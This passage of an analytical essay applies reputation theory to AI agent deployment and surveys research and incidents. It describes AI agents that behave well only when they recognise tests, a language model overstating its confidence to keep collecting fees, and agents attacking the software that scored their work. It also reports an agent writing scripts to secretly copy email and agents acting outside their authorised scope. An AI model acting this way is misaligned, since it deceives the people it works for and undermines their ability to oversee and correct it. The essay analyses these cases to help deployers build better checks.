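Between these extremes, the assistant's ability to recognise tests or real use matters a good deal. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (signs that a model took its situation for a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If a misaligned assistant recognises 20.6% of tests but never recognises real use, the company effectively loses a fifth of its tests, and the expected number of holes rises from 10 to about 13.

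Now suppose the assistant never recognises a test, but 1% of real tasks contain a sign that could occur only in real use. By behaving well on all other tasks, it can pass every test and still write about 100 security holes. More tests of the same kind wouldn't catch it. With 1,000 tests, waiting for a sign becomes the assistant's best plan once signs appear in more than about one real task in a thousand. So a deployer should worry more about real tasks that no test resembles, such as those involving access to a live bank account, than about the occasional test that looks artificial.

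Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models. The models apply even if an AI has no desires and doesn't consciously deceive anyone, as long as its training has produced behaviour that looks strategic. Diesel engines showed such behaviour when car makers programmed them to lower their emissions during official tests.

Agents can also mistake a real setting for a fictional one. AISI couldn't establish when its agents understood they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. If some thought nothing was real, their misconduct is weaker evidence about how they would behave in ordinary work, though they still targeted real people.

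### Whether the agent values its standing

A patient firm behaves well because future customers will see what it did. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that AI agents lack this motive by default, unlike employees with wide powers, who have careers and professional reputations to lose. In the model's terms, an agent's discount factor may be zero, in which case the 1989 theorem would guarantee nothing about its behaviour or payoff.

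The record of an agent that doesn't care about its standing can still be informative. Such an agent isn't behaving well to earn wider permissions, so its past conduct may be a fair sample of its future conduct, at least on similar tasks. A patient deceiver's record is much less informative, so the deployer can't assume that caring about the future makes an agent safer.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that does have a reputation to manage. A user can do a task herself or delegate it to the agent for a fee lower than the cost of doing it herself, but the agent may fail. The agent first reports whether its confidence is high or low. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one wants only to collect fees. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is. Like Ely and Välimäki's motorists, she learns about its work only if she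 hires it.

In the two-period version, a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected it to report honestly, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on every hard task without damaging its reputation.

Suppose one failure would make the user stop delegating. Let w be the weight that the agent puts on the present fee and 1 − w the weight on the next one. If a hard task succeeds with probability ρ, bluffing on every hard task pays when

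w > (1 − w)(1 − ρ).

Below this threshold, the agent bluffs only some of the time. A more patient agent doesn't bluff less often, because the user forgives its failures more often. The agent bluffs more if the user trusts it more at the start, and it bluffs on every hard task if its reputation could survive a failure.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role, told it the true chance of success and let it choose its report under 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the present. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed more when the present fee had more weight, and the bluffing rate jumped by 12 to 16 percentage points at the predicted threshold of w = 46%. But the jump occurred even where the agent's reputation was safe, so the model seems to have underestimated how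 much the user trusted it. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when she was certain to.

The model had to estimate its own accuracy on real mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. Its reports were also less useful inside the game for telling right answers from wrong ones.

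| | Outside the game | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Arghal and colleagues apply the rates measured in the first experiment to the two-period game. They estimate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent chose its reports, 71% of this loss would remain, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. If all agents were strategic, she would do better without one unless at least 64% of them were able.

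The experiment shows that a language model can weigh present fees against later trust fairly consistently when it is given incentives to do so. Because the experiment supplied those incentives, it doesn't show that deployed agents protect their reputation unprompted. An agent trained to maximise use or revenue might make the same trade-off.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents seem to have cared about their scores, a narrower concern than trust. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) draws on the August review by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study risks from AI. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about, or access to, the software that scored their work. An agent that works for a score has a reason to look good to the scorer, and it may find that easier than doing what the score is supposed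 to measure.

### After an update

Reputation depends on a player staying the same, or at least changing rarely, but AI agents can change often. A developer may replace the model under the same product name, and a deployer may alter the instructions or connect new tools. Shajari describes systems that revise their own prompts, skills and memory as they work, and argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after such a change just because it has the same name.

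Deployers face a problem similar to that of the households in Phelan's model, who can't see when the government's type changes. A deployer usually knows when an agent has been updated, but not whether the update changed its type. If one update in twenty makes an agent unsafe in some way, the deployer's belief that the agent is safe can't exceed 95% just after an update, however good its earlier record was.

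How quickly a new record can form depends on the task. A hypothetical agent gets a new model every nine weeks and handles 1,000 small tasks a day and one large transfer of money a week. Before the next update, it completes 63,000 small tasks, enough to bound their failure rate at about 0.005% if none fail. It completes only nine large transfers, and even if all nine succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 28%. The record on large transfers never gets much better, because it starts again with every update.

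According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. The incident followed a reset of the agent's context, the working record of what it had been doing. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may stem from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

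Two copies of a model with the same instructions and tools are closer to being one player than any two employees are. A deployer can therefore learn from the experience of thousands of others who use the same version, which would help most with rare, large tasks. But nobody can combine these records if deployers keep their incidents private.

### Acts that come before the lesson

In the repeated game, a patient firm could survive 43 surprises, but a deployer may not survive one, or may discover it too late. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, makes the same point about machine learning in general. Standard methods let a system try uncertain actions because later gains can make up for early mistakes. A medical robot can't make up for a fatal error, so Plaut recommends that a system with little evidence prefer inaction or ask a human mentor for help.

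The Hugging Face incident shows how fast a group of agents can act. As Graber recounts, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board they had found, and 684 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. Only 28 of the attackers stopped while they were still running. They gained nothing by it, since OpenAI's scoring software didn't make the check that worried them.

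The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. Its security team noticed on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. In both cases, the agents' activity went unnoticed for days, which is long enough for agents to take a great many actions.

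Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and causes irreversible harm in 0.1% of them. A deployer that finds out after eight days has suffered eight such harms on average, compared with about 0.04 if it finds out within an hour. Faster monitoring can therefore protect a deployer more than a much longer clean record, provided the deployer can still stop the agent.

Some agents also believed their own records were permanently contaminated, and called themselves "poisoned" after reading the message board. Graber treats this belief as part of what made their decision irreversible. Luo's incumbent is in a similar position after it gives in, because entrants will never forgive it. A player who thinks its reputation is lost has less reason to behave well, so a deployer that wants reputation to matter may need to leave an agent a way to recover from a mistake.

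### Smaller permissions and outside checks

A deployer can give an agent partial trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. An agent could qualify for them through a safety certificate or a good enough reputation score. High-stakes tasks would require permissions that adapt to the risk, and an agent would automatically lose access if it no longer met the required standard.

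Shajari's system also changes an agent's authority when circumstances change. Suppose a trading agent places an order in a queue, and a market disruption then undermines the evidence behind its trading limit. The system lowers the limit and gives the agent's authority a new version number. When the queued order reaches the market, the system rejects it because it carries the old number. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent likewise moves between levels of authority as its condition changes, and the thresholds for raising its authority differ from those for lowering it.

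Such systems don't need a theory of the agent's motives. If one task in 100 can do irreversible harm, a person can approve those tasks and leave the rest to the agent. With 1,000 tasks a day and a failure rate of 1%, irreversible failures would occur once every ten days on average without review. A reviewer who catches 95% of them would reduce this to once every 200 days. In AISI's most serious case, a person refused malicious code that an agent had proposed for a public software project. But AISI considers the margin of safety narrow in several cases, because it depended on someone being alert rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

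More uncertainty raises the value of delaying an irreversible deployment, and it can also raise the value of a trial with limited access. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that is unsure how quickly AI will improve. Suppose deployment turns out to be worth either 4 or −2, with equal odds. Deploying now is worth 1 on average, while waiting to find out and deploying only in the good case is worth 2, before discounting. If the possible values are 9 and −7, deploying now is still worth 1, but waiting is worth 4.5. This calculation assumes the firm will learn the true value, which a misaligned agent might prevent by behaving well during the trial.

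Giving an AI more autonomy is safe for the human in some settings. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that decides in each state whether to act or to ask. Under certain conditions, whenever the AI gains by acting where it used to ask, the human is no worse off. The main condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, roughly one in which a single shared measure tracks what either player gains from changing its own behaviour. This condition removes much of the conflict of interest that makes a deployer cautious, so anyone relying on the result must first justify assuming the condition.

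Graber's approach is to change the game so that misconduct doesn't pay, even if the agents' characteristics remain partly unknown. In the model, agents attack because they fear that someone will check how they obtained their answers, and they hope to alter the record that the check will use. Nobody attacks unless the agents' belief that such a check will happen exceeds

hazard / (hazard + power to alter the record),

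where the hazard is the loss they expect from attacking. If the two quantities are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the agents' power to alter the record is only a quarter of the hazard, it is 80%, and if they have no such power, they never attack. So a well-protected record can deter misconduct better than a strict check of a record that agents can change. The model describes the hundreds of agents that joined the attack, but not the few whose discoveries made it possible.

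The evidence also gives deployers some reasons for confidence. Of AISI's 122 runs, 112 involved no unsanctioned action, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar conduct outside testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI found the July incident had not affected customer data or its services. Outside evaluators can test such claims, and their findings deserve more weight than a developer's own because evaluators have less reason to overlook a failure. But an evaluator that relies on a developer for access must also manage its own reputation, and the developer may value a reputation for leniency.

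### Developers as reputation-builders

A developer fits reputation theory better than its agents do, because the developer outlasts any one model, wants future customers, and can usually understand how much a scandal would harm it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it. In the model, developers either pay extra to make their systems safe or risk a penalty. Users and developers both tend to copy whatever has worked well for others.

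Bashir and colleagues treat trust as checking less often. In one of their strategies, the user checks every round until they have seen three rounds of safe behaviour, then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, the user checks 4.75 times on average instead of ten. In one set of simulations, each side gains 4 from a system, safety reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1.

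| Cost of each check | What happens over time |
|---|---|
| Low | Developers become safe |
| 0.5 | Safety and vigilance rise and fall in cycles |
| 1 | Users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users abandon the systems |

Cheap checks can therefore lead developers to keep their systems safe even when penalties are weak. More generally, Bashir and colleagues find that systems are safe and widely used only when penalties exceed the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

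In this model, a developer is either safe or unsafe throughout its dealings with a user. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) also includes players who build up trust to exploit it, and finds that occasional checking still does well in many situations. But a user who checks a quarter of the time suffers an average of three unchecked betrayals before her first check. She may be able to tolerate this if each betrayal spoils only one round of work, but it may ruin her if the first one publishes her customers' data.

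Outsiders may also see only part of a developer's record. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it shares information with the state. If the allegation is right, customers who judged OpenAI by its public record were like buyers who can't see the reviews a seller has deleted.

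A costly decision can improve a developer's reputation. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Suppose a careful developer would make this decision with probability 90%, and a careless one under the same public pressure would make it with probability 45%. With these illustrative numbers, the decision doubles the odds that OpenAI is careful. The decision would be stronger evidence without the public pressure. Shelving the model also let OpenAI keep the choice of whether to release it, which publishing its weights would have ended.

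Promises about rare situations are harder to judge from a record. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on.

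That may be a good reason, and Anthropic changed the policy openly. But years of careful releases couldn't have shown whether Anthropic was a commitment type, because they didn't test the promise to stop. The new condition also makes a future test harder to interpret. If Anthropic carries on without adequate safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its word unless they know how far ahead of its competitors it is.
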